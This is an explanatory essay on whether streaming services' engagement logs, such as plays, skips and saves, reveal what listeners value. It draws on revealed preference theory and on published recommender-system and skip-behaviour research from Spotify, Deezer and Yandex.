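# Music streaming engagement data as evidence of what listeners value

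## What streaming services record and what revealed preference assumes

Music streaming services such as Spotify, Deezer and Yandex Music let people play songs on demand from a large catalogue, and they record what each person does. Engagement means any recorded use of a service, including plays, listening time, skips, replays, saves and return visits. The companies use these records to train recommender systems, which select songs for each listener, and they generally assume that people play, keep and return to music they like. Economists have long made similar inferences. They call a preference revealed if an observer infers it from what a person chose when other options were available, and stated if the person expresses it in words, a rating or a survey answer. How well engagement shows what listeners value depends partly on how closely listening to music resembles the choices economists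 had in mind.

### The record of one session

Suppose a listener opens an app in the evening, searches for a song by name and plays it to the end. She plays it again, saves it to her library and adds it to a playlist for running. Autoplay, a feature that keeps the music going once the listener's own selection runs out, then starts a second song, which runs its full length while she cooks. It follows this with a third, which she leaves after ten seconds. Her evening might look like this in the service's log:

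| Song | Why it started | Time heard | Other acts | Who picked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | In full | None | Listener |
| 1 (replay) | Listener restarted it | In full | Save, playlist add | Listener |
| 2 | Previous song ended | In full | None | Service |
| 3 | Previous song ended | 10 seconds, then skip | None | Service |

Real logs are more detailed in some respects. Brost, Mehrotra and Jehan (2019), in *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset*, released records of 160 million Spotify sessions, where a session is a stretch of listening with no more than 60 seconds of inactivity between songs. Each row covers one song and gives the date and hour, the song's position in the session, the length of any pause before it, how often the listener jumped forwards or backwards within it, whether shuffle was on, and what caused the song to start and stop. The public version gives only broad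 bands for how much of the song was heard: very brief, brief, most of it or all of it. It has no columns for saves, playlist additions or searches, although a service has to process all three to carry them out.

Nearly everything in such a log is implicit feedback, which is behaviour that the service treats as a judgement although the listener did not mean it as one. The listener who let song 2 run, for example, was making dinner. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement, such as pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Saves and playlist additions fall somewhere between the two, since people also use them simply to find a song again. *Yambda-5B* (2025), a dataset from Yandex Music, contains about 4.65 billion listens, 89 million likes and 12 million dislikes, or about one like or dislike for every 46 listens. A service that relied only on explicit feedback would therefore know very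 little about most of the songs people hear, so it has to interpret plays as well. *Revisiting Content-Based Music Recommendation* (2026) points out that plays have no true label of "positive" or "negative". Even a skip is ambiguous, because the listener may dislike the song or just not want to hear it at that moment.

The last column of the table, on organic and programmed listening, matters as much as the others. Listening is organic when users search for a song or play their own collection or a user-made playlist. It is programmed when an algorithm or an editor picks the songs. Yandex marks each event as organic or as the result of its algorithm's recommendation, and by that count recommendations produced 48.74% of listens and 42.30% of likes. Programmed listening is a wider category than Yandex's recommendations because it also includes editors' playlists. *Beyond the past* (2025), a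 study of nearly 900 million plays by more than 4 million Deezer users, includes only songs that the users selected themselves. The paper's reasons are that the recommender would bias the data and that people may follow suggestions passively, which makes a recommended play a less reliable sign of intent. The study counts a play as a listen from 30 seconds, the point at which a play usually earns royalties and counts as a stream.

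### Samuelson's idea and the weak axiom

Nineteenth-century economists explained purchases by utility, which they understood as the pleasure a good gives its buyer. By the 1930s most had given up measuring pleasure, but they still reasoned about what buyers felt. Paul Samuelson opened a 1938 paper in *Economica* by complaining that utility, once discredited as a psychological concept, could explain behaviour only circularly: people buy what has utility for them, and the proof of the utility is that they bought it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), his remedy was to define preference by choice and leave mental states out altogether.

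The basic rule is simple. If a person picks A from a set of options that also contains B, the choice counts as evidence that she prefers A to B, or at least likes it as well. Taken alone, a single choice can never embarrass this rule, since some ranking will always fit it. The theory gets its content from a requirement on several choices together, the weak axiom of revealed preference. For a person who picks exactly one option each time, it runs:

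*If she picks A from a set that contains B, she never picks B from a set that contains A.*

The general version allows for ties. C(M) denotes the options she finds acceptable in a set M. If M and N both contain A and B, with A in C(M) and B in C(N), then A must also be in C(N).

Suppose a listener picks one song from every possible menu of three songs, A, B and C. If she plays A whenever it is offered, and B when the menu is B and C, her choices satisfy the axiom and fit only one ranking, with A first, B second and C third. But if she plays A when all three are offered and B when the menu is only A and B, no strict ranking can produce both choices, because the first reveals that she prefers A to B and the second reveals that she prefers B to A.

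Choices can satisfy the weak axiom and still fit no preference ranking if some menus are never observed. Suppose an observer sees only menus of two songs, and the listener plays A over B, B over C, and C over A. No two of these choices break the weak axiom, because no pair of songs comes up twice, but together they form a cycle. If she is then offered all three songs, she must violate the axiom, because whichever song she plays, she has already played one of the others in preference to it. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) states the general result that, when every menu is on record, a person's choices fit a preference ranking if and only if they satisfy the weak axiom.

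Real records of choices are never complete, and much of the later theory deals with the gaps. Beck (2024) traces the main steps in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker introduced a stronger axiom, which also rules out circular preferences, and showed that the choice-based theory then has the same implications for demand as the older utility theory. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of observed choices. Economists now fit such functions to observed choices and use them to predict choices from new menus. A streaming service does much the same when it estimates what someone will play next.

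### What the inference needs

The observer must know what the options were. If a listener played song A, we can infer that she preferred it to song B only if B was also available. In a shop with posted prices, an economist can work out what else the customer could have bought for the same money, and revealed preference theory developed in this setting.

Revealed preference also assumes that the person was aware of the options. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) gives the example of someone who reads only the first page of search results and picks the best item on it. If she would have preferred an item on the second page, an observer who assumes that she considered everything will wrongly conclude that she prefers the one she picked. Similarly, a listener may have left a song unplayed because she was never shown it, not because she rejected it, and services expose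 their listeners to songs very unequally.

Masatlioglu and his co-authors show that choices can still reveal some preferences when people overlook options. They assume only that removing an option a person hadn't noticed doesn't change which other options she notices. If her choice changes when an unchosen option is removed, she must have noticed that option and preferred her original choice to it. The listener who played A from the full menu and B when C was missing contradicts herself on the standard reading, but under this assumption her choices show that she noticed C and preferred A to it. They don't settle whether she prefers A or B, since she may have overlooked B the first time or A the second. The method is ingenious but demanding, because the observer must see the same person choose both with and without the same option.

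Revealed preference also assumes that people choose by weighing their options. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and takes the one on top. An observer would conclude that the chooser thinks candidate A is better, even though the chooser has read neither file. They also describe a person who, through some fault of reasoning, always picks what makes him least happy. His choices satisfy the weak axiom, but the ranking an economist would infer from them is the reverse of his true ranking. Consistent choices therefore don't guarantee that the observer has found what the person wants. Mistaken beliefs can also mislead the observer. In an example Beck borrows, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream, which doesn't show that he likes wasabi. Similarly, playing a cover version doesn't show that a listener likes it if they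 thought it was the original.

Preferences must also stay the same from one choice to the next. Otherwise, two choices that seem to conflict may only reflect a change of mind. Choices can also differ because circumstances do. Beck discusses a woman who drinks coffee one day and tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her tastes have not changed. An economist can restore consistency by describing the options more finely, as "tea before a meeting" and "coffee on a quiet day", or, for music, "this song at the gym" and "this song at bedtime". But if every occasion counts as a different option, no choice ever repeats, and the weak axiom no longer rules anything out.

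### Sen's criticism and the economists' reply

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected to the theory on more general grounds. In "Rational Fools", a 1977 essay that the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes, he observed that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, express her idea of what should be done and describe what she actually does. These can differ. A parent who repeatedly plays the same nursery song on a car journey may be making a good choice, but that choice doesn't show that the parent likes the song.

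Sen later examined the axioms themselves. In one of his examples, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the bowl or nothing, and she politely takes nothing. Had there also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her choices violate the weak axiom in the same way as those of the listener who switched between A and B, though there is nothing wrong with her reasoning. Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. If he is right, an analyst who finds an apparent contradiction in a listening history cannot tell from the history alone whether it is a real one.

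Many economists reply that this criticism does not apply to their theory, because they use "preference" to describe a pattern in choices. On their view, to say that a person prefers A to B is just to say that they would choose A when B was available. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, write that "Standard economics does not address mental processes". Hédoin, in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, examines a modern version of this defence, according to which Sen's arguments do not undermine the theory. The approach is attractive because the same model can cover people who deliberate, people who follow habit and people whose reasons nobody knows.

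Beck is not persuaded, because an account that treats preferences as mental states, identified by what they do and not by how the brain produces them, would be just as general. And if a preference is only a pattern in choices, then "she played it because she prefers it" means that she played it because she plays it, which is close to the circular reasoning Samuelson wanted to escape.

The economists' reply defends the theory by withdrawing the claim that people value what they choose. A streaming company that only needs to predict the next play can accept this without loss, but it does not help someone who claims that listeners *value* what they play. Rubinstein and Salant make the corresponding point about their own profession. They argue that when economists judge whether people are better off, they have mental preferences in mind, and they need some reason to think that choices reflect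 those preferences.

### One autoplayed song

The log entry for Song 2, which played while the listener cooked, records the song and the hour. It also records that the song began because the previous one had ended and that it played to the end without a skip.

A listener who plays a song could have skipped it, searched for anything else in the catalogue or turned the music off, but the log doesn't record which alternatives she had in mind. Researchers therefore can't use the weak axiom of revealed preference to check the inference from plays to preferences, because playing A on Monday and B on Tuesday can violate the axiom only if both songs were options on both days. The Spotify data are a partial exception. For some sessions in which songs came up in uniformly random order, Brost and colleagues supply the whole playlist, so researchers know which songs could have come next and with what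 probability. But the software, rather than the listener, selected songs from that playlist.

The log entry also doesn't show that the listener was aware of what she was choosing or deliberated about it. She may not have known what would play next, and the service would have recorded the same entry if the song had played in an empty kitchen. Letting a song continue requires no action, so the Deezer study excluded such plays. The log is more useful for judging whether her preferences are stable, because its dates can show whether she later sought the song out, though further recommendations may have changed her taste by then.

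If she was listening, she probably found putting up with song 2 no worse than the trouble of changing it. This compares a song with an interruption, so it is weak evidence of how she would rank song 2 against other songs. Song 1 is better evidence. She typed its name, so it is reasonably certain that she knew of it and chose it deliberately. But the log does not record what she passed over, and an observer can infer only that she preferred song 1 at that moment to whatever else came to mind.

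## How a recommender learns taste from plays and playlists

Spotify has about 750 million monthly users and more than 100 million tracks, according to *Personalization in the Era of LLMs*, a talk by one of its engineers (Verma, 2025). Most listeners have never played most songs, so a recommender has to estimate how each listener would respond to songs she hasn't heard. It usually does this by collaborative filtering, which draws on the behaviour of other people. If many listeners who play song 1 also play song 4, someone who has played only song 1 will probably like song 4.

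### Matrix factorisation

Play counts can be arranged in a table with a row for every listener and a column for every song. Almost all the cells contain zero. Matrix factorisation gives each listener and each song an embedding, which is a short list of numbers, and multiplies the two lists to predict the value in their shared cell. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) adapted this method to implicit feedback, and researchers still build on their version. The paper used television viewing data, but the method applies directly to music.

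The input is r, the number of times a listener has played a song. Hu and colleagues do not try to predict r itself, because a high count need not mean strong liking. A viewer may watch her favourite film once and a series she merely quite likes every week. Instead they derive two quantities from r. The preference p is 1 if the listener has ever played the song and 0 if she hasn't. The confidence c is the weight that p receives, and it grows with the number of plays:

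*c = 1 + αr*

The constant α sets how fast confidence grows, and a value of 40 worked well in their experiments.

To make a prediction, the model multiplies the matching numbers in the listener's embedding x and the song's embedding y, and adds up the results. If x is (0.9, 0.1) and y is (0.6, 0.6), the prediction is 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.6. Real embeddings are longer, with between 10 and 200 numbers in this study, and nobody decides in advance what each number stands for. An algorithm adjusts them all to make the following loss as small as possible:

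*loss = Σ c(p − x·y)² + λ(Σ|x|² + Σ|y|²)*

The first sum runs over every pair of a listener and a song, including all the pairs with no plays. The part multiplied by λ penalises large numbers in the embeddings, which keeps the model from fitting accidents in the data. The same prediction of 0.6 costs very different amounts depending on the play count:

| Plays | Preference p | Confidence c | Squared error | Penalty |
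|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 41 | 0.16 | 6.56 |
| 10 | 1 | 401 | 0.16 | 64.16 |

An error on a song with ten plays therefore adds about ten times as much to the loss as the same error on a song with one. To reduce the loss, the algorithm has to give each listener an embedding that produces high predictions for the songs she has played. Listeners with similar histories end up with similar embeddings, so each also gets high predictions for songs that only the others have played. The service recommends the songs with the highest predictions.

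The model treats an unheard song as weak evidence that the listener doesn't like it, although the listener may never have come across it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the weight on an unheard song could depend on whether it was available. They kept the weight uniform mainly to save computation. Their algorithm holds the song embeddings fixed and solves exactly for the listener embeddings, then does the reverse, repeating the cycle about ten times. Because every unheard song has the same weight, most of the calculation is identical for all listeners, and the computer can do it just once per round.

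The researchers trained the model on four weeks of viewing from about 300,000 set-top boxes. They then took the programmes each person watched for the first time in the following week and checked how far down that person's ranking these came. A random ranking would put them 50% of the way down on average. Ranking by popularity put them at 16.46%, and the model, with 200 numbers per embedding, put them at 8.35%. Separating preference from confidence clearly helped. With 100 numbers, a model of the raw counts scored 13.40%, one that used p alone 10.49%, and the full model 8.56%. The weights therefore improve predictions of what people will watch. But the researchers point out that a recommender is supposed to find things people would otherwise have missed, and they did not see how to evaluate that without in-depth user studies and surveys.

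These results come from a variant of the weight, c = 1 + α log(1 + r/ε), with ε set at 0.00000001. The researchers adopted it because some counts ran into the hundreds, for example when a recorder taped the same programme for many hours a day. With α still at 40, one viewing has a weight of about 738 and ten viewings about 830, so the weight depends almost entirely on whether the person watched at all.

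They also tried to discount programmes that came on only because the viewer had stayed on the same channel, much as autoplay brought on song 2. The third programme after a change of channel counts as half a viewing, and the fifth as about 2% of one. But the logarithmic formula removes most of this discount, because it gives 2% of a viewing a weight of about 577, nearly four-fifths of the weight of a full viewing, and p is still 1. Both formulas assume that more plays justify more confidence. Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* that researchers have seldom tested this assumption.

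### Song embeddings from playlists

A playlist contains information that play counts lack, because someone has decided that its songs belong together. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) describes how Spotify used this information at the time. The company applied word2vec, an algorithm designed to give similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts, treating each playlist as a document and each song as a word. It trained the algorithm on more than 850 million playlists, mostly made by users. Spotify had already filtered out playlists that were too short to be informative, too long to have a coherent theme, or not recently updated by users.

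If a listener's running playlist contains five songs, with song 1 in the middle, the algorithm hides song 1 and predicts it from the embeddings of the other four. It then adjusts the embeddings slightly to make song 1 a more likely prediction. After many such adjustments, songs that often share playlists have similar embeddings. Each embedding has 40 numbers, and Spotify retrained the embeddings daily to include new releases. It measured how similar two songs are by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The embedding of "Yesterday" by the Beatles is close to that of John Lennon's "Imagine".

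Anderson and colleagues then represent a listener's taste by the average embedding of the songs she has heard, weighted by how often she played each one. This puts her in the same space as the songs, so a service can look for songs near her. But a song that played while she cooked shifts the average as much as one she searched for. If she plays metal at work and lullabies to her child at night, the average lies between them, possibly near music she never plays. A short distance between two songs is also hard to interpret. People make playlists for running and dinner parties as well as for genres, so two songs may be close because they suit the same occasion, whether or not the same people enjoy both.

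*Generalized User Representations for Transfer Learning* (Fazelnia, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate system at Spotify. It gives each song two embeddings of 80 numbers, one from playlists and one from the sound of the recording. It combines these for the songs each listener played over the past week, month and six months, and adds information such as her country and devices. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, reduces all this to 120 numbers. The designers wanted a general summary of the listener for other models to use, so they did not train the network to predict her next song. Each of those other models has its own target, such as whether she will follow a particular artist.

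### Sequence models

The order of the songs doesn't affect an average, but sequence models use it because what someone has just played often helps predict what they will play next. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), most large platforms have switched to sequence models for extending playlists.

Two influential designs, SASRec (2018) and BERT4Rec (2019), use a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The transformer turns a listening history into an embedding using attention, which weights each song by its relevance to the prediction. SASRec predicts each song from the ones before it, such as song 10 from songs 1 to 9. BERT4Rec hides random songs in the history and predicts each one from the songs on both sides of it. To make a recommendation, it adds a blank at the end of the history and fills it in.

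A common way to turn the result into probabilities is to compare the embedding of the history, h, with the embedding v of every song:

*P(next song is i) = exp(h·vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(h·vⱼ)*

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum over all songs makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training raises the probability of the song that came next. Since the sum has a term for every song in the catalogue, engineers usually estimate it from a sample of songs.

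A recommender gives a high probability to songs that often followed similar listening histories in its training data. A song may have followed them because listeners wanted it or because an earlier recommender put it there. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (Khrylchenko, Matveev and colleagues, 2025) points out that models such as SASRec are usually trained only on positive interactions, so their predictions mix the chance that a listener was shown a song with the chance that she liked it. Suppose a service offered song A 90 times and song B ten times, and listeners played A through 45 times and B nine times. In training data made up only of completed plays, A would appear five times as often as B, although listeners played B through 90% of the times it was offered and A only 50%.

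The Yandex researchers' own model, Argus, makes two predictions. It predicts which song comes next, given the listener's history and the context, such as whether she is searching or listening to recommendations. It trains for this task on data that include songs she rejected, and the researchers say the model partly learns to imitate earlier recommenders. Argus also predicts how she will respond to a given song, for instance whether she will skip or like it. Between songs A and B, this second prediction would favour B.

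Yandex deployed a version of Argus that has 126 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and can take in 8,192 past events. In an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new system, it increased total listening time by 2.26% and the likelihood of a like by 6.37%. Argus also differed from its predecessors in size and in the length of the history it used, so these gains can't be attributed to separating the two predictions alone.

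### The ranking stage

Services rarely run their most computationally demanding models on the whole catalogue. In the traditional arrangement Verma describes, a quick method narrows millions of items down to a few hundred candidates, and one or more slower models then rank them. The ranker typically estimates how likely the listener is to engage with each candidate. Because the service shows the highest-scoring candidates first, engagement becomes the system's goal as well as its evidence about taste.

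Spotify's Home page consists of shelves, which are rows of music, podcasts or audiobooks. Historical listening is mostly music, so a ranker trained on it tends to neglect everything else. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that adjusts the mix of music and podcasts to the user and the moment. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that chooses an action to suit the circumstances and observes the reward only for that action.

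Spotify's bandit has a fixed set of possible mixes, such as 70% music and 30% podcasts. For each mix, a neural network predicts the probability that the user will stream something, based on her past listening, her device, the time of day and similar information. The system selects the mix with the highest probability as its target and looks for the set of shelves, I, that maximises

*(1 − λ)s(I) − λKL(p, q)*

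Here s(I) is the total of the shelves' predicted relevance scores. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the actual mix q is from the target p. If the target is 70% music and 30% podcasts, a page with that mix has a divergence of 0, and a page with 90% music and 10% podcasts has a divergence of about 0.15. The constant λ determines how much relevance the system will give up to get closer to the target.

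The system draws the target mix at random in 1.5% of cases. Unlike ordinary listening logs, these cases show how people respond when their options change for reasons unrelated to their tastes.

The reward is 1 if the user streams anything from the page and 0 if she doesn't, regardless of how long she listens or whether she enjoys it. Spotify tested the bandit against a system that matched the mix to each user's past 90 days. With the bandit, the rate at which users streamed the podcasts they were shown rose by 36.6%, the rate for all content by 3.93% and total minutes streamed by 1.28%. The company deployed it in March 2025. Feijer and colleagues write that their reward "focuses on short-term engagement" and leave long-term satisfaction to future work.

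### Foundation models and generative recommenders

At Spotify, each product has traditionally had its own team and model. The company is now moving towards foundation models, which engineers train once on broad data and then use for many tasks. *AI Product Management at Spotify* (Lindström, Vohra and Corona) describes one such model, a language model built for recommendations. It serves internal teams that define a good recommendation differently.

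Many of the new systems are generative. They produce an item's identifier piece by piece, as a language model generates a sentence, instead of scoring a list of existing candidates. Engineers give each item a semantic ID, a short code that begins the same way for similar items, because titles are too ambiguous and a separate symbol for each of 100 million tracks would be unwieldy. In Verma's example, Ariana Grande and Bruno Mars have six-part codes that share their first two parts because both make pop. To produce the code, the computer commonly finds which of a fixed set of reference points is nearest to the item's embedding and records that point's number. It then subtracts the point from the embedding and repeats the procedure on the remainder.

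Yandex has applied this approach to music. *Sona Technical Report* (Sona Team, 2026) describes a single model that encodes up to 8,192 events from a listener's history, generates three-part codes for candidate songs and ranks the results. It replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the rankers that followed them. Yandex tested it for seven days on smart speakers, in a stream that starts without the user specifying an artist, genre or mood. Active users rose by 4.53%, listening time by 6.30% and likes by 11.42%. Yandex has not yet deployed Sona on full traffic. The team wants a test lasting several months, and has noticed that Sona recommends a smaller part of the catalogue than the existing system.

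Sona's measure of similarity also comes partly from that existing system. To give related songs similar codes, the engineers trained an embedding model on pairs of songs. Between 220 and 240 million pairs came from sets of songs that the existing recommender had served together, and only 20 million came from songs that the same people tended to listen to. Two songs may therefore have similar codes largely because an earlier algorithm grouped them.

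*Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues, 2026) describes GLIDE, a podcast recommender adapted from a small open language model. GLIDE can be told to suggest either familiar or unfamiliar shows. In a 21-day A/B test, it increased streams of shows outside people's current habits by 5.4%, and of shows entirely new to them by 14.3%. During development, human raters preferred a different version from the one that best predicted people's actual listening. The best predictor had scored well by recommending more popular episodes, which the raters judged a poorer match for users' interests. A related Spotify model handles search, recommendation and explanations together for a catalogue of more than 10 million items. *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* (De Nadai, D'Amico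 and colleagues, 2026) reports that it beat specialised models in offline tests.

Other services use language models differently. Lee, Joyee and colleagues at Amazon Music build codes for songs from audio, credits and descriptions as well as from consumption patterns (*Hierarchical Tokenization of Multimodal Music Data for Generative Music Retrieval*, 2026). In 2025, Deezer deployed a language model that writes captions for its personalised playlists but does not choose the songs (*Music Playlist Captioning at Scale with Large Language Models*, 2026).

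Language models also make it easier for people to state their preferences. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes written taste profiles that a language model produces from Spotify users' listening. A user can add a note such as "more jazz", which the system keeps separate from her observed behaviour. The paper compares the profiles with behavioural embeddings on a measure that equals 1 if the track a person later played always ranks first. The profiles scored 0.937, the embeddings 0.956 and the two together 0.962. Because the profiles come mostly from behaviour, this comparison doesn't test stated preference against revealed preference. Requests for more of something moved the recommendations in the right direction, but the system had trouble with requests for less.

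### Where designers decide what counts as liking

In each method, someone has to decide which acts count in a song's favour. The decision enters at a different step each time:

| Method | Step at which the designer decides | What counts as liking |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | Converting play counts into p and c | Any play, with more confidence for more plays |
| Playlist embeddings | Averaging songs into a listener's taste | Every play, equally |
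| SASRec and BERT4Rec | Selecting the events that make up a history | Whatever the designer labels as positive |
| Argus | Choosing which responses to predict | Responses such as a like or a long listen |
| Spotify's bandit | Defining the reward | A stream from any shelf |
| Sona | Ranking the acts and weighting the scores | A like above a play, and a play above a skip |

The thresholds also vary. Hu and colleagues set p to 1 after any viewing, but in their test data they ignored viewings of less than half a programme. Sguerra and colleagues count a play on Deezer as positive once it reaches the usual 30 seconds. For podcasts, D'Amico and colleagues separate "meaningful engagement from incidental listening" at ten minutes of a show within 28 days, citing an analysis of listening behaviour and internal user research. Two datasets in *Semantic IDs for Music Recommendation* (2025) record different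 kinds of feedback. In Spotify's radio sessions, a play is positive and a skip negative, while the data from Pandora, an American radio service, use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

An experiment by the Sona Team measured the effect of one such decision. Their system ranked songs by a general engagement score plus a separate prediction of whether the listener would press "like", and the engineers varied only the weight on that prediction, using the same trained models throughout. With no weight on it, listening time was 2.05% higher than under the existing recommender, and likes did not change significantly. A moderate weight raised listening time by 2.45% and likes by 6.56%. With double that weight, the gains were 2.28% and 11.93%. A company that regards likes as the better sign of value would choose the heaviest weight, but one that cares only about listening time would have little reason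 to prefer it to the moderate weight.

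## What a skip says about a song

A listener skips a song by leaving it before it ends. Few people press a dislike button, so skips are the most common negative signal in a listening log. A service that ranks a play above a skip, as Yandex's does, assumes that people skip songs they don't want to hear. But people also skip songs they like, and they let some songs they dislike play to the end.

### How often people skip

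*The Skip*, a 2014 post by Paul Lamere on the blog Music Machinery, analysed several billion Spotify plays. It counted a skip whenever a listener left a song before the end, whatever the reason. Listeners skipped 24.14% of songs within five seconds, 35.05% within 30 seconds and 48.6% before the end, so about half of all skips happened in the first five seconds. The average listener skipped 14.65 times an hour, or about once every four minutes. *The Skipping Behavior of Users of Music Streaming Services* (Montecchio, Roy and Pachet, 2019) repeated the analysis on plays from August 2018 and confirmed the results.

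Parris (2026), in *How Do Music Listening Habits Change With Age?*, found that younger listeners skip more on AccuRadio, a free internet radio service smaller than Spotify. Lamere had found the same on Spotify, where young teenagers skipped well over half of their songs and people in their thirties skipped about 35%.

These rates depend on the definition of a skip. If someone leaves a four-minute song after 45 seconds, Lamere would count that as a skip. Sguerra and colleagues, who use a 30-second threshold, would count it as a positive listen. It would not count as positive in the benchmark tests for *Yambda-5B*, which require at least half the song to be played.

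Skipping also varies with circumstances. In Lamere's data, people skipped 51.1% of songs on mobile devices and 40.1% on desktop computers. British listeners skipped least during sleeping and working hours, and most in the morning and at the end of the day. Lamere concluded that people skip more when they are paying attention to the music and have time to choose it. If that is right, a song people mostly play at work will have a lower skip rate than an equally well-liked song they mostly play on the bus.

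### When people leave a song

Montecchio and colleagues at Spotify counted how many listeners skipped at each point in a song, and called the resulting curve the song's skip profile. A typical profile is very high in the first few seconds and then low, apart from some spikes. It rises again near the end, where many songs fade out.

The researchers collected more than 3 billion skips of 100 popular songs over three months in 2018 and tested whether a song can be identified from its profile. They took a song's profile from one day and ranked the profiles of all the songs on other days by how closely they matched it. The ranking scored 0.886 on a measure that equals 1 if every profile of the same song comes first, while a random ranking scored 0.014. When they compared countries instead of days, the score was 0.939, against 0.017 for a random ranking. Listeners in different countries therefore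 skip a song at much the same moments.

In the 100 most-streamed songs on Spotify, skips spiked about 3.5 seconds after the start of each verse, chorus or other section, as marked by a professional musician. The researchers suggest that listeners need part of this time to realise they no longer want to hear the song, and the rest to reach the button. Using skip profiles alone, a small neural network located the section boundaries more accurately than six existing methods that analyse the audio.

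Donier (2020), in *The universality of skipping behaviours on music streaming platforms*, models the skip rate as a sum of three parts:

*λ(t) = start(t) + Σ λₘk(t − tₘ) + end(t)*

Here λ(t) is the proportion of the remaining listeners who leave per second at time t. The first part is high when the song begins and quickly dies away, and the last rises as the song nears its end. The middle part adds a surge of size λₘ for each musical event m, usually a transition, at time tₘ. All the surges have the same shape, k, which peaks about five seconds after the event and takes roughly another 15 seconds to fall by half. This shape fitted the data for six genres, for free and paid accounts, and for songs whether or not Spotify had recommended them. The overall amount of skipping varied more, and people skipped classical music and jazz much less than other genres.

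Across a large audience, the timing of skips mostly reflects the song. A listener who skips just after the second chorus begins may have been half listening until the change caught her attention, so exactly when she skipped is poor evidence of her taste.

The profiles are much weaker evidence of whether a particular person skips at all. Montecchio and colleagues put all the profiles on the same scale before comparing them, so the agreement they found between countries applies only to the shape of the curve, not to how many people skip. They also left out the first five seconds, when about half of all skips occur. Because each profile combines many plays, it would look the same whether one listener in ten always skipped the song or every listener skipped it one time in ten. People who always skipped the song would probably dislike it, whereas occasional skips by everyone would have more to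 do with mood or circumstances.

### Skipping liked songs and finishing disliked ones

Listeners skip many songs even when they have chosen the music. Lamere reported a skip rate of about 46% for albums listeners had picked, compared with about 55% for radio based on an artist. Some of those skips may reflect dislike of particular songs, but there are many other possible explanations. *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization* (Mei, Bembom and Ehmann, 2024) points out that people may give a song a thumbs-up and later skip it because they have heard it too often. Parris describes skipping a favourite song several times because it didn't feel right at the time.

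People also skip to get to something else. Lamere thought that for many listeners skipping was the easiest way to browse, and that some skipped to avoid advertisements. A song's strengths can also lead people to skip it. Lamere found that songs with very strong hooks had high skip rates, and suggested that they demand too much attention from someone who is working or studying. Ambient music, which is easy to ignore, had very low skip rates.

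The AccuRadio data give another hint that skipping and disliking differ. Listeners there can rate songs from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 effectively bans the song for them. Younger listeners skipped more songs than older ones but gave higher ratings on average. Parris's explanation is that a skip has no lasting consequences, so people use it for songs they are tired of or aren't in the mood for. The comparison is only suggestive, because people choose which songs to rate and younger listeners also try more channels.

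A disliked song may play to the end because nobody is paying attention, or because skipping is inconvenient. *Hard Negative Sampling for Music Recommendation* (Mei, Bembom and Ehmann) mentions people who are driving or playing music at a party. A listener may also have run out of skips. In 2014, according to Music Machinery, most subscription services limited people without a premium account to about six an hour.

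Stoikov and Wen, in *Evaluating Music Recommendations with Binary Feedback for Multiple Stakeholders*, tried to avoid the problem of passive listening with Piki, an app that plays 30-second clips and doesn't let users search or skip. Users can press "dislike" after three seconds but must wait six to press "like", and they earn a small payment for each set of ratings. They disliked 61% of the clips. This shows how often people may dislike music they haven't chosen when they have to rate it, but the figure isn't comparable with a skip rate because the app picked a third of the songs at random.

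None of these researchers asked a sample of listeners why they skipped or stayed, so their data can't show how common each reason is.

### Predicting the next skip

A 2019 competition used the sessions that Brost and colleagues released. Entrants received a listening session of 10 to 20 songs and had to predict which songs in the second half the listener would skip. *Why People Skip Music?* (Meggetto, Revie and colleagues, 2023) used the same data to study what makes skips predictable. In its samples, people played about 51% of songs only briefly, which the study counts as a skip.

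They trained a neural network on the listener's behaviour, the context (such as the hour and the type of playlist) and 28 features of each song, including its key, tempo and duration. They first noticed that the competition data gave away part of the answer, because they included the length of the whole session and the reason each song had ended. With these removed, the network was right about the first song in the second half of the session 77.3% of the time. Then they retrained it with one kind of information missing:

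| Information removed | Accuracy on the first song |
|---|---|
| None | 77.3% |
| All features of the song | 77.3% |
| Type of playlist | 77.2% |
| Length of the pause before the song | 76.9% |
| Reason the song started | 47.9% |

Knowing why a song started helps so much because it shows what happened to the previous song. A listener who let that song play to the end will probably let this one play too, and a listener who pressed the forward button will probably press it again. Pauses gave the network a little more information. Songs played after a long pause were less likely to be followed by a skip, perhaps because the listener had spent the time looking for something she wanted.

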